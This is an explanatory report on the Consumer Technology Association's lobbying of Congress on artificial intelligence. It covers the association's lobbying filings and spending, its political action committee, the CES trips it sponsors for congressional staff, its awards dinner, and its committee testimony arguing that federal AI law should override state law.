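# The Consumer Technology Association's lobbying of Congress on artificial intelligence

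## What the Consumer Technology Association is and what its lobbying reports show

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) is a US trade group of more than 1,200 technology companies and the owner of CES, the technology show held in Las Vegas each January. It started in 1924 as the Radio Manufacturers Association and, after several name changes, was called the Consumer Electronics Association from 1999 to 2015, according to Wikipedia's *Consumer Technology Association*. CTA lobbies Congress on tariffs, car radios, telehealth and other subjects. On artificial intelligence, it wants a single, light national framework that overrides state AI laws. Its lobbying filings are the obvious place to start in judging how much Congress listens to it, though they are less informative than their length suggests.

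### A lobby with a trade show behind it

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) is a 501(c)(6) business league, and the law doesn't cap how much such a group may lobby. CTA's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2021), which covers 2020, lists CES as its largest program and "government and legal affairs" as its second largest.

CES funds most of CTA's other work. Siviq's *Consumer Technology Association*, an online presentation of the group's tax data, lists $153.8 million in revenue for 2024. Of that, $123.8 million was program revenue, meaning fees CTA earned from its own activities. The pandemic gives a rough idea of how much program revenue comes from CES. The January 2021 show took place only online, and program revenue fell from $127.4 million in 2020 to $18.3 million in 2021, according to ProPublica's *Consumer Technology Association*.

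CTA's income does not depend much on what Congress is doing in a given year. Lobbying and political costs were about 4.5 percent of its spending in 2024, and it ended that year with net assets of $293.9 million, so it could afford to lobby much more than it does.

Gary Shapiro was already president of the Consumer Technology Association in 1999 and led it until this year. On February 10, 2026, the association announced that Kinsey Fabrizio, who had earlier run CES and membership, would succeed him. Fabrizio became chief executive in May, and Shapiro is now executive chair. *International Delegation Program*, the association's brochure for CES 2027, lists them with these titles. Michael Petricone, the chief lobbyist, is more important for dealings with Congress. Petricone has held the senior government affairs post since at least 2013 and earned $995,829 in 2024. Petricone is also treasurer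 of CTAPAC, the association's political action committee.

### Preemption, ceilings and floors

Much of the argument in Congress over AI law is about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. The practical effect depends on whether the federal rule is a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If Congress required AI developers to publish a safety plan, California could also demand an outside audit of the plan under a floor but not under a ceiling. CTA wants a ceiling, and in March 2026 it praised the Trump administration's AI framework in a press release headed "One Nation, One Rulebook".

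Committees examine such bills partly through hearings, where witnesses testify in person and have to answer members' questions. An organization that isn't invited to testify can still send a written statement for the record, which the committee may choose to include. No one questions the statement's author or has to read it.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires an organization with its own lobbyists to file a lobbying report every quarter. The organization gives a single total for its lobbying expenses that quarter. Under codes for broad issue areas such as trade or health, it also lists the issues and bills it lobbied on, the chambers and agencies its lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names. Outside lobbying firms file a separate report for each client that includes the fee.

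### What CTA spends

The Consumer Technology Association (2022) reported spending $750,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2022, and its spending has since risen. Wikipedia lists $3.92 million for 2023 and $4.98 million for 2024, citing OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that adds up the quarterly filings. These figures are second-hand, but they are very close to the lobbying and political costs CTA declared on its 2023 and 2024 tax returns, which Siviq reproduces.

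| Year | Lobbying total (OpenSecrets, via Wikipedia) | Lobbying and political costs on the tax return | Fees to outside lobbyists on the tax return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3,920,000 | $4,031,898 | $2,171,420 |
| 2024 | $4,980,000 | $5,022,966 | $2,311,303 |

The tax figure is about 3 percent higher in 2023 and less than 1 percent higher in 2024, so the yearly totals look sound. They rose by 27 percent from 2023 to 2024. But they end before the fight over preemption reached Congress in 2025 and 2026, so they can't show whether it made CTA spend more.

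It is less clear what the dollars cover. The form offers three accounting methods. Method A uses the Disclosure Act's definition of lobbying, which covers contacts with federal officials and the work behind them. Method B follows a tax rule for charities. CTA used Method C in the 2022 report, which follows section 162(e) of the tax code, the rule that stops businesses from deducting their lobbying costs.

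Section 162(e) is broader than the Disclosure Act. It takes in lobbying of state legislatures, and also "grassroots" campaigns that urge the public to press for or against a bill. CTA does a fair amount of work in the states: Wikipedia lists its testimony against right-to-repair bills in Vermont, Washington, Massachusetts and Nevada. Some of the $4.98 million that OpenSecrets counts as federal lobbying therefore probably went to state capitals, and the reports give no way of working out how much. (CTA was very likely still using Method C in 2024. The tax return also follows section 162(e), and under Method A the two columns would have little reason to agree so well.)

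Roughly half of CTA's lobbying money goes to outside firms. BGR Government Affairs has worked for CTA since April 2012, according to the U.S. Senate's lobbying database. The database entries for four other firms start later: S-3 Group in April 2023, McDermott+ in January 2024, Mercury Public Affairs in November 2024 and Ridgeline Advocacy Group in April 2026. McDermott+ handled digital health, including AI, until August 31, 2026, and reported $30,000 for its last quarter, according to the lobbying news site Legis1. The firm was closing down, so the end of its contract does not indicate that CTA lost interest in AI.

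When CTA pays S-3 Group, S-3 reports the fee as income and CTA includes the same fee in its own expenses. Congress.wiki's *Consumer Technology Association* puts S-3's fees at about $200,000 over four reports, and adding them to CTA's total would count them twice. Adding all the outside fees of 2024 would give about $7.3 million instead of $4.98 million.

The outside firms also employ most of the former officials who lobby for CTA. Of CTA's 32 lobbyists in 2024, 24 had previously worked in government, according to OpenSecrets figures cited in Wikipedia. CTA's own quarterly reports from 2022, 2025 and 2026 name only three to five people each, so most of the 32 must have worked at outside firms. Lobbyists in older engagements include Vic Fazio, a member of Congress for two decades, who appears in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Consumer Technology Association*, and Jeff Loveng, once chief of staff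 to Representative Bill Shuster, who appears in another ProPublica list. CTA is presumably paying for such people's contacts, but the OpenSecrets count does not show that any of the 24 contacted anyone about AI.

### Two reports compared

The reports are more useful for showing what CTA lobbied on than what it spent. The report for the third quarter of 2022 and the *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, which Petricone signed on July 20, each cover 14 issue areas. The 2022 report mentions AI in only one of them, consumer safety, on the same line as virtual reality and augmented reality, and names one lobbyist for that area, Tiffany Moore. It lists facial recognition and driverless cars under other headings, without using the words "artificial intelligence" there.

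By 2026 there are four areas: consumer safety, the computer industry, health, and a combined heading for labor and antitrust. CTA named Petricone, Pat Pelletier and Catherine Pugh as lobbyists across those areas.

The Great American AI Act is the only bill in the 2026 report with AI in its title. It has no bill number because it was still a discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released it on June 4, less than four weeks before the quarter ended. A looser definition of an AI bill could also include the Chip Security Act, the National Commission on Robotics Act and the SELF DRIVE Act, on automated vehicles. The FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill drawn from the June draft, is not in the report because its sponsors introduced it three days after Petricone signed the report.

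A report from between the two dates suggests that the change was gradual. The *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter of that year mentions AI in three of 14 areas and lists one AI bill, the CREATE AI Act, whose full title includes the words "Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence".

The increase from one area to four depends partly on how CTA filled in the form. In 2026 it entered the identical phrase, "Issues related to artificial intelligence", under both consumer safety and the computer industry, and it entered the Chip Security Act in three places. A single meeting could account for several entries. The person signing had also changed, from Moore to Petricone. The rise is probably real, since a named AI bill is harder to attribute to form-filling than a stock phrase, but it is a rise in mentions, which can't be converted into hours or dollars.

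### What the reports leave out

CTA's lobbying reports don't list a separate amount for AI. CTA gives one total for the quarter, which covers lithium-ion batteries and Medicare as well as AI. Congress.wiki estimates the amount for each issue by dividing each filing's total evenly among the issues in it, but the even split is an assumption, and there is no reason to think it is right.

Other evidence suggests that AI was not among CTA's top lobbying priorities until recently. According to Wikipedia, the bill CTA lobbied on most often in the 2023–2024 Congress was the AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act, with 12 reports, followed by a privacy bill with eight and a car-repair bill with seven. So it isn't clear that AI was a major focus in the year CTA's lobbying spending reached $4.98 million.

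CTA does not state its position on AI in the reports either. "Issues related to artificial intelligence" could describe lobbying for strict federal rules or for none, and CTA lists the Great American AI Act by title only, without saying whether it was for the act, against it or asking for changes. The law does not require filers to state a position on the form, but they can. In the same *Lobbying Report*, under communications, CTA wrote that it was "Opposing a mandate" of a new television broadcasting standard.

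The reports are just as vague about whom CTA contacted. Under the computer industry, the issue area that includes the Great American AI Act, CTA listed "U.S. Senate" and "U.S. House of Representatives" but no member, committee or date. Under health, it listed three agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, but those contacts could have been about hearing aids rather than AI.

Lobbying reports don't cover some spending that might shape opinion. Siviq lists grants that CTA made to several policy groups for general support in 2024: $35,000 to Americans for Tax Reform, $25,000 to the Center for Democracy & Technology, $18,743 to the R Street Institute and $12,000 to the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together state legislators and businesses. The grants are small and the groups disagree about a lot, so they are weak evidence of a campaign for preemption.

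### Campaign money

CTAPAC collects money from executives of member companies and gives it to federal candidates and party committees. Over the two-year 2024 election cycle, it received about $424,000 and spent about $561,000, drawing on its savings. Those figures are sums of the monthly reports in ProPublica's *Consumer Technology Association Pac*; the smaller totals at the top of that page, $225,474 and $345,647, cover only calendar 2024. Most of the spending seems to be contributions. In February 2024, for example, contributions made up $74,500 of the $76,626 it spent, according to ProPublica's *Consumer Technology Association Pac March 2024 Monthly Report* (2024). For the 2026 cycle, ProPublica's figures cover only the first month, January 2025, when CTAPAC received $70,254 and spent $16,000.

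Contributions in the 2024 cycle, including personal gifts from people at CTA, came to $519,287, and 55 percent went to Republicans, according to Wikipedia. The Senate and House Republican party committees each got $30,000. Representatives Mariannette Miller-Meeks, with $19,900, and John Curtis, with $15,000, came next.

Obernolte and Trahan are not among those four, but the list does not rule out a CTAPAC gift to Obernolte's campaign. Federal law limits a committee like CTAPAC to $5,000 per candidate per election, or $10,000 for a primary and a general election together, so even the largest gift it could make to his campaign would not have reached Curtis's total.

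The association's political action committee, CTAPAC, gave about 60 percent of its contributions to Republicans in the 2018 cycle, when they held the House, and about 60 percent to Democrats in the 2022 cycle, when Democrats held it. This pattern suggests that the committee wants access to whichever party is in charge.

### Beside the big spenders

CTA's lobbying budget is middling for the industry. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports that Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, based on an analysis by the political reform group Issue One. That is well above what CTA spent in all of 2024. Alphabet spent $4.13 million in the same quarter, Anthropic $1.56 million and OpenAI $1.02 million. CTA's 2024 average of about $1.25 million a quarter would put it between Anthropic and OpenAI.

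The pattern is similar over a full year. In 2025, Microsoft spent $10.1 million on lobbying, ByteDance $8.3 million and OpenAI $2.99 million, according to Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories*.

If anything, these comparisons overstate CTA's lobbying of Congress on AI, because its total probably includes state lobbying and covers 14 issue areas, while AI is the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies' lobbying is also growing fast. Anthropic spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025.

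CTA is even smaller by number of lobbyists. According to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 of them, Microsoft 63, Meta 55, Intuit 51 and Amazon 48. CTA had 32 lobbyists in 2024, including those at outside firms, so it would have ranked behind Amazon even if all of them had worked on AI. Public Citizen also found that the number of AI lobbyists had grown by nearly 170 percent in three years, so CTA's move from one issue area to four may have done little more than keep pace with that growth.

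## How the association meets members of Congress: CES, paid travel and awards

CTA has fewer lobbyists than Microsoft or Meta, but it owns CES, which members of Congress and their staff travel to every January. It has some of them speak there, pays for many of the trips, and presents awards in Washington each spring. The public record of much of this is more detailed than the lobbying reports, because programs, videos and travel forms include names and dates.

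### The policy program at CES

CTA runs two overlapping programs for officials at CES. The Innovation Policy Summit is a series of panels on subjects such as AI, trade and self-driving cars. The invitation-only Leaders in Technology Program provides hotel rooms, meals, guided tours of the show floor and evening receptions. CTA expected more than 200 international, federal, state and local officials and staff to attend in January 2026, according to its *U.S. Government Leaders Join the CES 2026 Lineup* (2025).

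The Consumer Technology Association's *U.S. Government Speakers* lists 25 people for CES 2026. Four were senators, all in the Democratic caucus, and none were House members. Of the rest, 19 worked for federal agencies or the White House and two were governors. This suggests that the CES stage is a better way for CTA to reach the executive branch than to reach Congress, and that its contact with the House happens mostly in the audience.

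The senators appeared on January 9, the last day of the show, on a panel led by Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat and former computer programmer. Rosen first visited CES as a senator in 2019, decided to bring colleagues every year, and was leading the panel for the fourth time, according to her office's *At CES 2026, Rosen Leads Senate Panel on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Gary Peters of Michigan joined her. All three sit on the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the legislation CTA cares about. CTA had also announced Amy Klobuchar, but Rosen's office does not name her among the panelists. Rosen would have good reason to attend regardless of what CTA wanted, since CES is a large event in her home state.

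The three senators talked a good deal about the risks of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026) reports that Luján cited research on leukemia treatments that had strong results overall but did not help Hispanic and Native American children, who were largely missing from the trial data. He warned that AI systems trained on incomplete data would repeat such failures at scale unless policymakers examined the systems' inputs as closely as their outputs. Peters called for transparency about training data and decision-making when governments use AI in services, procurement or public safety. Rosen raised the problem of bias in systems trained on historical data, and framed the session around where guardrails were needed as well as how to promote innovation.

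Peters's point differs considerably from CTA's case for a light framework but does not directly oppose it. He was talking about government use of AI, and Congress could require that kind of transparency and still override state laws. Neither Rosen's office nor Broadband Breakfast reports that any of the three discussed preemption. But CTA plainly does not invite only lawmakers who agree with it, so a speaking slot at CES is poor evidence of a member's views. CTA also posted a video page for the panel, *Senate Perspectives on Emerging Tech Policy* (2026), which makes the panel the most open of its contacts with Congress.

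Earlier lineups included Republicans. For CES 2024, CTA announced Rosen, Luján and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, in a release reprinted by Startups Magazine as *U.S. Sens. Rosen, Lujan, & Lummis, Other Senior U.S. Government Officials*. For CES 2023, it announced a panel with Representatives Yvette Clarke, Jay Obernolte and Darrell Issa, and a visit by Steven Horsford and ten other members of the Congressional Black Caucus, according to Startups Magazine's *CES to Host U.S. Energy Secretary Jennifer M. Granholm*. CTA does not seem to have named any members of Congress yet for CES 2027, which opens on January 6. That would not be unusual, since it announced Rosen for the last show on December 9 (Consumer Technology Association, *Top White House Tech Experts, Senators, and Agency Leaders Headline Policy Talks*, 2025) and the other senators two weeks later.

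### Trips that CTA pays for

The fullest account of the paid trips is *Tech lobby uses glitzy electronics show to woo key house policymakers* (2024), by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism at the University of Maryland. The center's reporters built a database of about 17,000 privately funded trips by House members, their staff and their families. From 2012 to 2023, CTA paid for House staffers to attend CES about 400 times and for representatives to attend about 34 times, together roughly one in 40 of the trips in the database.

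The trips are cheap for CTA. In 2023 it spent almost $90,000 on at least 45 House travelers, or about $2,000 each, a total equal to about 2 percent of its lobbying spending that year. In 2024 it paid for trips by at least 42 House staffers, 21 of whom worked for the Energy and Commerce Committee or its members. CTA would especially want to reach them because the committee handles privacy bills and much of the legislation on AI.

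It is less clear that CTA picked them out, since it invites almost everyone. The Senate list in CTA's *Private Sponsor Travel Certification Form* for CES 2026 consists of all 100 senators plus Sherrod Brown, who had left the Senate at the start of 2025. The House lists cover most representatives and many of their aides. CTA is more selective with committee staff, and it mentions committees such as commerce, judiciary and transportation. Still, staffers who work on technology are also the most likely to accept, which could explain much of the 21.

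The trips are legal because of a narrow exception in a 2007 law. Congress passed the law after the lobbyist Jack Abramoff was convicted in 2006 for using lavish trips and gifts to influence lawmakers. It bars lobbyists from playing more than a minimal role in arranging a trip and from accompanying the traveler on any part of it. But an organization that employs lobbyists can pay for one day of programming related to the traveler's duties, and for two nights in a hotel if the place is far enough from Washington.

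CTA plans its trips to fit that exception. Its *Primary Trip Sponsor Form* justifies the second night by the time difference and the travel needed for a full day of events. CTA's *Helpful Information for Attending the LIT Program at CES 2026* tells guests to arrive after 3 p.m. on the first day, take part on the second, and catch one of the earliest flights home on the third. Guests can stay an extra night at their own expense, with the ethics committee's approval, but can't attend any more of the program.

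House travelers must ask the Committee on Ethics for approval at least 30 days before a trip and file a disclosure with the House Clerk within 15 days of returning. CTA completes its own forms before and after the trip. The paperwork puts the traveler's name, the agenda and the exact cost on record.

The Howard Center's count ends with the 2024 show, but individual filings confirm that the trips continued. For January 2025, the association filed forms for Chloe Anduiza, an aide to Representative Clarke (Consumer Technology Association, 2025), and Alex DeRiso (Consumer Technology Association, 2025). For January 2026, it filed one for David Brewer, deputy staff director of the House Judiciary Committee (Consumer Technology Association, 2026).

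| Traveler | Dates | Transportation | Lodging | Meals | CES registration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe Anduiza | January 7–9, 2025 | $726.46 | $962.00 | $470.20 | $149.00 | $2,307.66 |
| Alex DeRiso | January 8–10, 2025 | $763.45 | $962.00 | $286.20 | $149.00 | $2,160.65 |
| David Brewer | January 6–8, 2026 | $518.61 | $990.00 | $482.50 | $149.00 | $2,140.11 |

The Consumer Technology Association's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026) covers a fourth traveler, Benjamin Van Sickle, from the office of Representative Ryan Zinke. Four travelers are far too few to estimate how many went in either year, but their costs suggest that the price per person has changed little since 2023.

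How much a guest hears about AI depends on the day. Brewer's agenda for January 7 included a session on AI policy, safety and large language models, a tour of the self-driving exhibits, and a dinner with technology executives from 6:30 to 10 p.m. Guests on January 8 had sessions on digital assets, quantum computing and battery safety, but none with AI in the title. They also had one called "The Litigation Tax: How Lawsuits Stifle U.S. Innovation", which suggests that the panels are not neutral.

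The main objection to the trips is that they are not neutral. The law limits guests to one day but lets CTA choose the program. A former Republican committee staffer who had attended several times told the Howard Center, "This isn't an academic exercise," and said CTA picks the panelists its members want. Lobbyists are barred from accompanying travelers, but they can still speak on panels. In January 2024 Danyelle Solomon, a registered lobbyist for Microsoft, told an audience that included congressional staff that the country could use a federal privacy law.

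CTA also wants a federal privacy law, as long as it overrides state laws. At the same show, Tim Kurth, chief counsel of an Energy and Commerce subcommittee, said on a panel that Congress should pass a privacy law before turning to AI. Three months later, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's chair and Kurth's boss, and Senator Maria Cantwell released a draft that would have preempted state privacy laws. Kurth was already arguing for the bill on stage, so it is hard to tell whether the industry influenced him at the show or he was there to win its support.

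In a written reply to the Howard Center, Shapiro, then chief executive, called the 2007 law "extremely restrictive" and argued that it limits lawmakers' ability to learn about new technology. CTA has long made this argument. Roll Call's *Aides Take Advantage of Rules to Extend Trips* (2013) described staffers who had found ways to stay beyond the single day. Petricone replied in *Expo Provides Lawmakers With a Valuable Look at New Technology* (2013) that congressional leaders need to know technology, and that the policy sessions let them exchange ideas with public-interest advocates as well as startup founders.

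The defense is reasonable for something like a self-driving car, which a staffer will understand better after seeing one. It is much weaker for preemption, because a show floor can't demonstrate who should make the rules. Some former staffers asked the Howard Center why a conversation with a lobbyist in Las Vegas deserves more scrutiny than the same conversation in Washington. One answer is that a Washington meeting doesn't usually include a paid hotel stay, such as two nights at the Encore. The reporters could not learn much about whether the trips change anyone's mind. They contacted more than 75 former staffers and five representatives, but only six former staffers agreed to talk, all anonymously.

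The Howard Center for Investigative Journalism's summary of the wider project, *Planes, trains and luxury stays*, concludes that the travel reforms are not working. The reporters described CTA as following the letter of the law, so their complaint is about what Congress chose to allow.

The count of about 434 House trips is also an incomplete measure of who goes to CES. The Howard Center did not examine Senate travel because the Senate's forms do not give sponsors and destinations in an easily analyzed format. CTA's guide also tells congressional guests that they can skip the ethics paperwork if they pay for the flight, hotel, meals and $149 registration fee themselves. Guests who do so would not appear in a count of sponsored trips.

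### CES on the Hill and the Digital Patriots dinner

Every spring CTA holds Tech Week in Washington, when its staff take member companies around Congress to discuss policy with lawmakers. The week includes CES on the Hill, a small version of the trade show. The Consumer Technology Association's *CES on the Hill Brings the Future of Technology Directly to Policymakers* (2026) lists 21 exhibitors for the event on April 22, 2026. Google planned to show AI tools for government and business, Meta its AI glasses, Tesla a humanoid robot and a driverless taxi, and Waymo its self-driving system. TeroAI brought a tool for analyzing data on congressional districts. Members of Congress could attend a preview before the general opening.

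CTA gets the same kind of contact from this event as from Las Vegas, without the flights or the one-day limit. The public record is much less complete, because guests who live and work in Washington have no trip to disclose. CTA's announcement, *CES on the Hill* (2026), names the exhibitors but none of the lawmakers it expected, and describes the audience only as members of Congress and "key Hill staff".

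In April 2024, Howard Center reporters watched Catherine Pugh, who has since become one of the three lobbyists CTA names for AI, walk Representative Obernolte up the sidewalk after an event. "We're really excited about all your work on AI," Pugh told him. CTA had already paid for him to attend CES in 2022 with his son, where he gave opening remarks on a cybersecurity panel and attended sessions on AI. It had also announced him as a speaker for 2023.

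At its Digital Patriots dinner on April 21, 2026, CTA gave awards to Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat; Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican; and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The dinner honors officials whose policies CTA considers good for the industry. In *CTA Honors Top U.S. Tech Policymakers and Industry Innovators* (2026), the association praises Paul for supporting free trade and light regulation, and Obernolte and Lieu for leading the House AI Task Force.

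The trade publication TWICE reported the speeches in TWICE's *CTA Honorees Urge Congress For AI Regs, Free Trade*, and found in them a "unified warning" about the need for a national AI strategy. The quotations are less unified than that:

- Obernolte came closest to CTA's position. He complained of "50 different states going 50 different directions on AI regulation", said that startups could not cope with the complexity, and asked for a balanced federal framework that also protects against misuse.
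- Lieu called AI disruptive, "mostly in a good way", but wanted guardrails because even the most advanced language models still make things up. He also thought that legislation specific to AI would not be enough to help people whose lives it disrupts.
- Paul talked about trade. His speech, as TWICE quotes it, was an attack on tariffs and on his own party's support for them, with nothing about AI.

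An award is an inexpensive way for CTA to thank lawmakers and put them in front of a friendly audience. Obernolte gave his speech six weeks before he and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, which was useful timing for CTA. But CTA tends to honor people for policy positions they already hold, and Obernolte's appearance at the dinner is better evidence that he and CTA agree than that CTA persuaded him.

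### The AI caucuses and the House AI Task Force

The award is also the clearest documented link between CTA and an AI group in Congress. The House AI Task Force, a bipartisan group with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair, published its recommendations in December 2024. CTA praised the task force for promoting a "sector-specific, risk-based" approach, meaning separate rules for fields such as health or transport, with stricter rules where the danger is greater. The dinner took place 16 months after the report, so the award can't have influenced the recommendations. Pugh's conversation with Obernolte took place while the task force was at work, but a compliment on a sidewalk is weak evidence of influence.

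The House and Senate AI caucuses are informal groups of members interested in AI. Neither CTA's announcement of the awards nor the Howard Center's investigation mentions a formal tie between CTA and the caucuses, such as a partnership or a joint event. One could still exist, since caucus members can meet a trade group in Washington without filing a travel disclosure.

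## What the association tells congressional committees about AI

CTA has made about a dozen submissions on AI to congressional committees since 2018. Such submissions usually leave a public record, unlike private conversations with caucus members. Only two involved someone from CTA testifying in person and taking questions from members. Shapiro did so on April 18, 2018, and Fabrizio, then the association's president, did so on September 17, 2025. Both appeared before subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee, which mostly investigates the federal government and writes few laws for private companies.

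Shapiro also joined a Senate AI Insight Forum in November 2023. A bipartisan group of senators held nine of these forums to complement committee hearings, according to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*. The other submissions are all written, either as replies to senators' letters or as statements for the record.

| Date | Committee or forum | Form | Main request or subject |
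|---|---|---|---|
| April 18, 2018 | House Oversight, information technology subcommittee | Oral testimony | Light regulation, worker training |
| June 20, 2023 | Senate Commerce, consumer protection subcommittee leaders | Reply to a letter | How members use federal guidance on AI risk |
| September 2023 | Senator Bill Cassidy, Senate health committee | Reply to a questionnaire | CTA's new AI framework |
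| November 8, 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forum | Statement and discussion | Preemptive privacy law, protection from lawsuits |
| April 2, 2025 | House Judiciary, antitrust subcommittee | Statement for the record | Federal framework that preempts conflicting state rules |
| May 2025 | House Energy and Commerce | Statement for the record | State AI moratorium |
| September 3, 2025 | House Energy and Commerce, health subcommittee | Statement for the record | Industry standards, Medicare payment |
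| September 10, 2025 | Senate Commerce, science subcommittee | Statement for the record | National framework, praise for a moratorium |
| September 17, 2025 | House Oversight, cybersecurity and information technology subcommittee | Oral testimony | Ten-year pause on enforcing state AI laws |
| January 14, 2026 | House Science, research subcommittee | Statement for the record | National framework, end of the state "patchwork" |

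The table omits three earlier submissions to Energy and Commerce subcommittees, which the Consumer Technology Association's *Shaping the Responsible Future of AI for a Better World* lists without dates.

CTA's website has a page for a May 2025 statement, the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA E&C Statement for the Record on State AI Moratorium* (2025). An Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on the moratorium on May 21, but the contents list in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026) includes no letter from CTA, though it includes letters from two other technology trade groups, TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council. CTA may have written its statement for the committee's vote on the moratorium a week earlier instead. CTA also had no witness at the hearing, where the business witnesses were Sean Heather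 of the US Chamber of Commerce and Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst.

### From light regulation to a ten-year pause

In 2018, Shapiro praised "light-touch regulation" in *Testimony of Gary Shapiro* and asked Congress to make sure AI "isn't singled out for unnecessary over-regulation". Most of CTA's other requests were about retraining workers, immigration, trade and patents, and it did not ask for preemption. Shapiro was fairly frank about jobs, citing an estimate that automation put 13 million American jobs at risk.

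By 2023 CTA wanted federal law to override state laws, and in return it offered a framework for regulating AI. It published this National AI Policy and Regulatory Framework in September, and Ambrosio (2023), in *CTA Outlines Approach Governing AI Policy, Research and Standards*, described it as "a measured and balanced approach to rules". The framework drew on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June CTA had answered two senators' questions about how its members were using the NIST guide (Consumer Technology Association, 2023), and in September it pointed Senator Cassidy to its own framework.

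CTA's framework would have made some of this compulsory. Companies that develop or deploy AI systems would have had to adopt procedures to identify, measure and manage the risks, with further duties for "high-risk" systems. In comments to NIST, the Consumer Technology Association (2024) extended some of those duties to businesses that only use an AI system's output in a high-risk application. In exchange, Congress would have expressly preempted all state and local AI regulation.

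Shapiro (2023) told the Senate forum in *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro* that the plan also included a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for companies certified as following an accepted standard for managing AI risk. A company could get this certification from an outside body or certify itself.

In April 2025 the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked the House Judiciary subcommittee for a federal framework that preempts "conflicting" state and local mandates, rather than all of them. It urged Congress to rely on voluntary standards and named two that it publishes. It also said Congress could, cautiously, let copyright holders opt out of having AI companies train models on their work.

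Five months later the opt-out was gone and the moratorium had been added. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) had endorsed the moratorium in a May letter to the Speaker of the House, and on September 10 it praised the White House for calling for one (Consumer Technology Association, 2025). Under the 2023 plan, states would have lost their power when Congress enacted federal rules, but the moratorium would take it away without waiting for those rules, which Congress might never pass.

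In January, the Consumer Technology Association (2026) reused much of the September 10 text for a subcommittee that Obernolte chairs. But it replaced "a moratorium on the state-by-state patchwork" with "an end to" the patchwork, a phrase that fits many more kinds of bill.

CTA does not always raise preemption. In its September 3 letter on health care, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Congress to recognize industry standards and complained that Medicare's time-based payments reward inefficient work. It also noted that it helped launch the Congressional Digital Health Caucus in 2024. The caucus's co-chairs, Troy Balderson and Robin Kelly, both sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee. CTA's tie to this caucus is closer than any on record between CTA and the AI caucuses.

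### Fabrizio's case for preemption

The hearing of September 17, 2025, lasted 78 minutes, and six members attended. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) is the full transcript. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, presided. Fabrizio testified under oath alongside Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness.

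Fabrizio asked for a ten-year pause on enforcing state and local AI laws, a federal privacy law, and limits on lawsuits against AI companies. She also wanted Congress to leave copyright law alone, on the grounds that "simply reading or processing content" is not infringement. The case for the pause is set out most fully by Fabrizio (2025), in *Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio*, the written version:

1. Legislators in all 50 states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, many with conflicting definitions, requirements and liability rules.
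2. A startup can hardly find its way through so many rules, and each dollar it spends on lawyers is a dollar it can't spend on engineers. About 80 percent of CTA's members are startups or small and mid-sized firms.
3. China is investing billions in AI. If American companies slow down, the United States could lose whole industries, along with its influence over global standards.
4. Europe's AI Act shows what rigid rules do. Companies are already holding back consumer features there.
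5. A pause would stop the patchwork from growing while Congress writes one national framework.

Fabrizio traced that framework to CTA's 2023 plan. It would include guardrails for transparency, accountability and safety, meaning "baseline expectations" about whether companies can explain, document and test their systems. It would set principles rather than "prescriptive checklists" so that the rules could keep up with the technology, and it would protect companies from speculative lawsuits. She left out the 2023 plan's most demanding requirements for companies, which were compulsory risk procedures and extra duties for high-risk systems.

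### How well the case holds up

The figure of 1,000 counts bills, most of which never become law. Turner Lee told the same hearing that 38 states had enacted more than 100 measures since January. According to *A Single Federal Standard Is Essential for America's AI Leadership*, Shapiro later gave both numbers for 2025, with more than 1,200 bills introduced and over 100 enacted. By those figures, about one bill in twelve passed. Fabrizio told Mace that small firms can't compete when there are "a thousand different potential laws", but companies don't have to comply with bills that haven't become law.

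Still, 100 new laws in a year is a lot for a company with no lawyer, and a careful company will also track bills before they pass. Neither number shows how many of the laws apply to private companies or how many contradict each other. A company can often comply with two different laws by following the stricter one. This fails only when the laws have incompatible requirements, and Fabrizio gave no example of that.

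She also did not cite a compliance cost or name a startup that state AI laws had harmed. The May hearing at Energy and Commerce produced a little more evidence. Bhargava recalled founding a digital-asset company that struggled against larger rivals because it lacked the lawyers to check the rules state by state. This was first-hand evidence, but not about AI. Heather, who also favored preemption, cited an estimate of 330,000 euros for complying with one element of Europe's act. He said he didn't know of good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's AI law, since the states were not yet enforcing such laws.

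That is a fair explanation for the missing data, and basic economics supports Fabrizio's argument. Legal work is largely a fixed cost, so it burdens a ten-person firm more than it burdens Google. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, was worried about his state's law when he signed it, and he later supported a federal moratorium. But states could address the startup problem by exempting small companies while still applying their laws to the largest ones.

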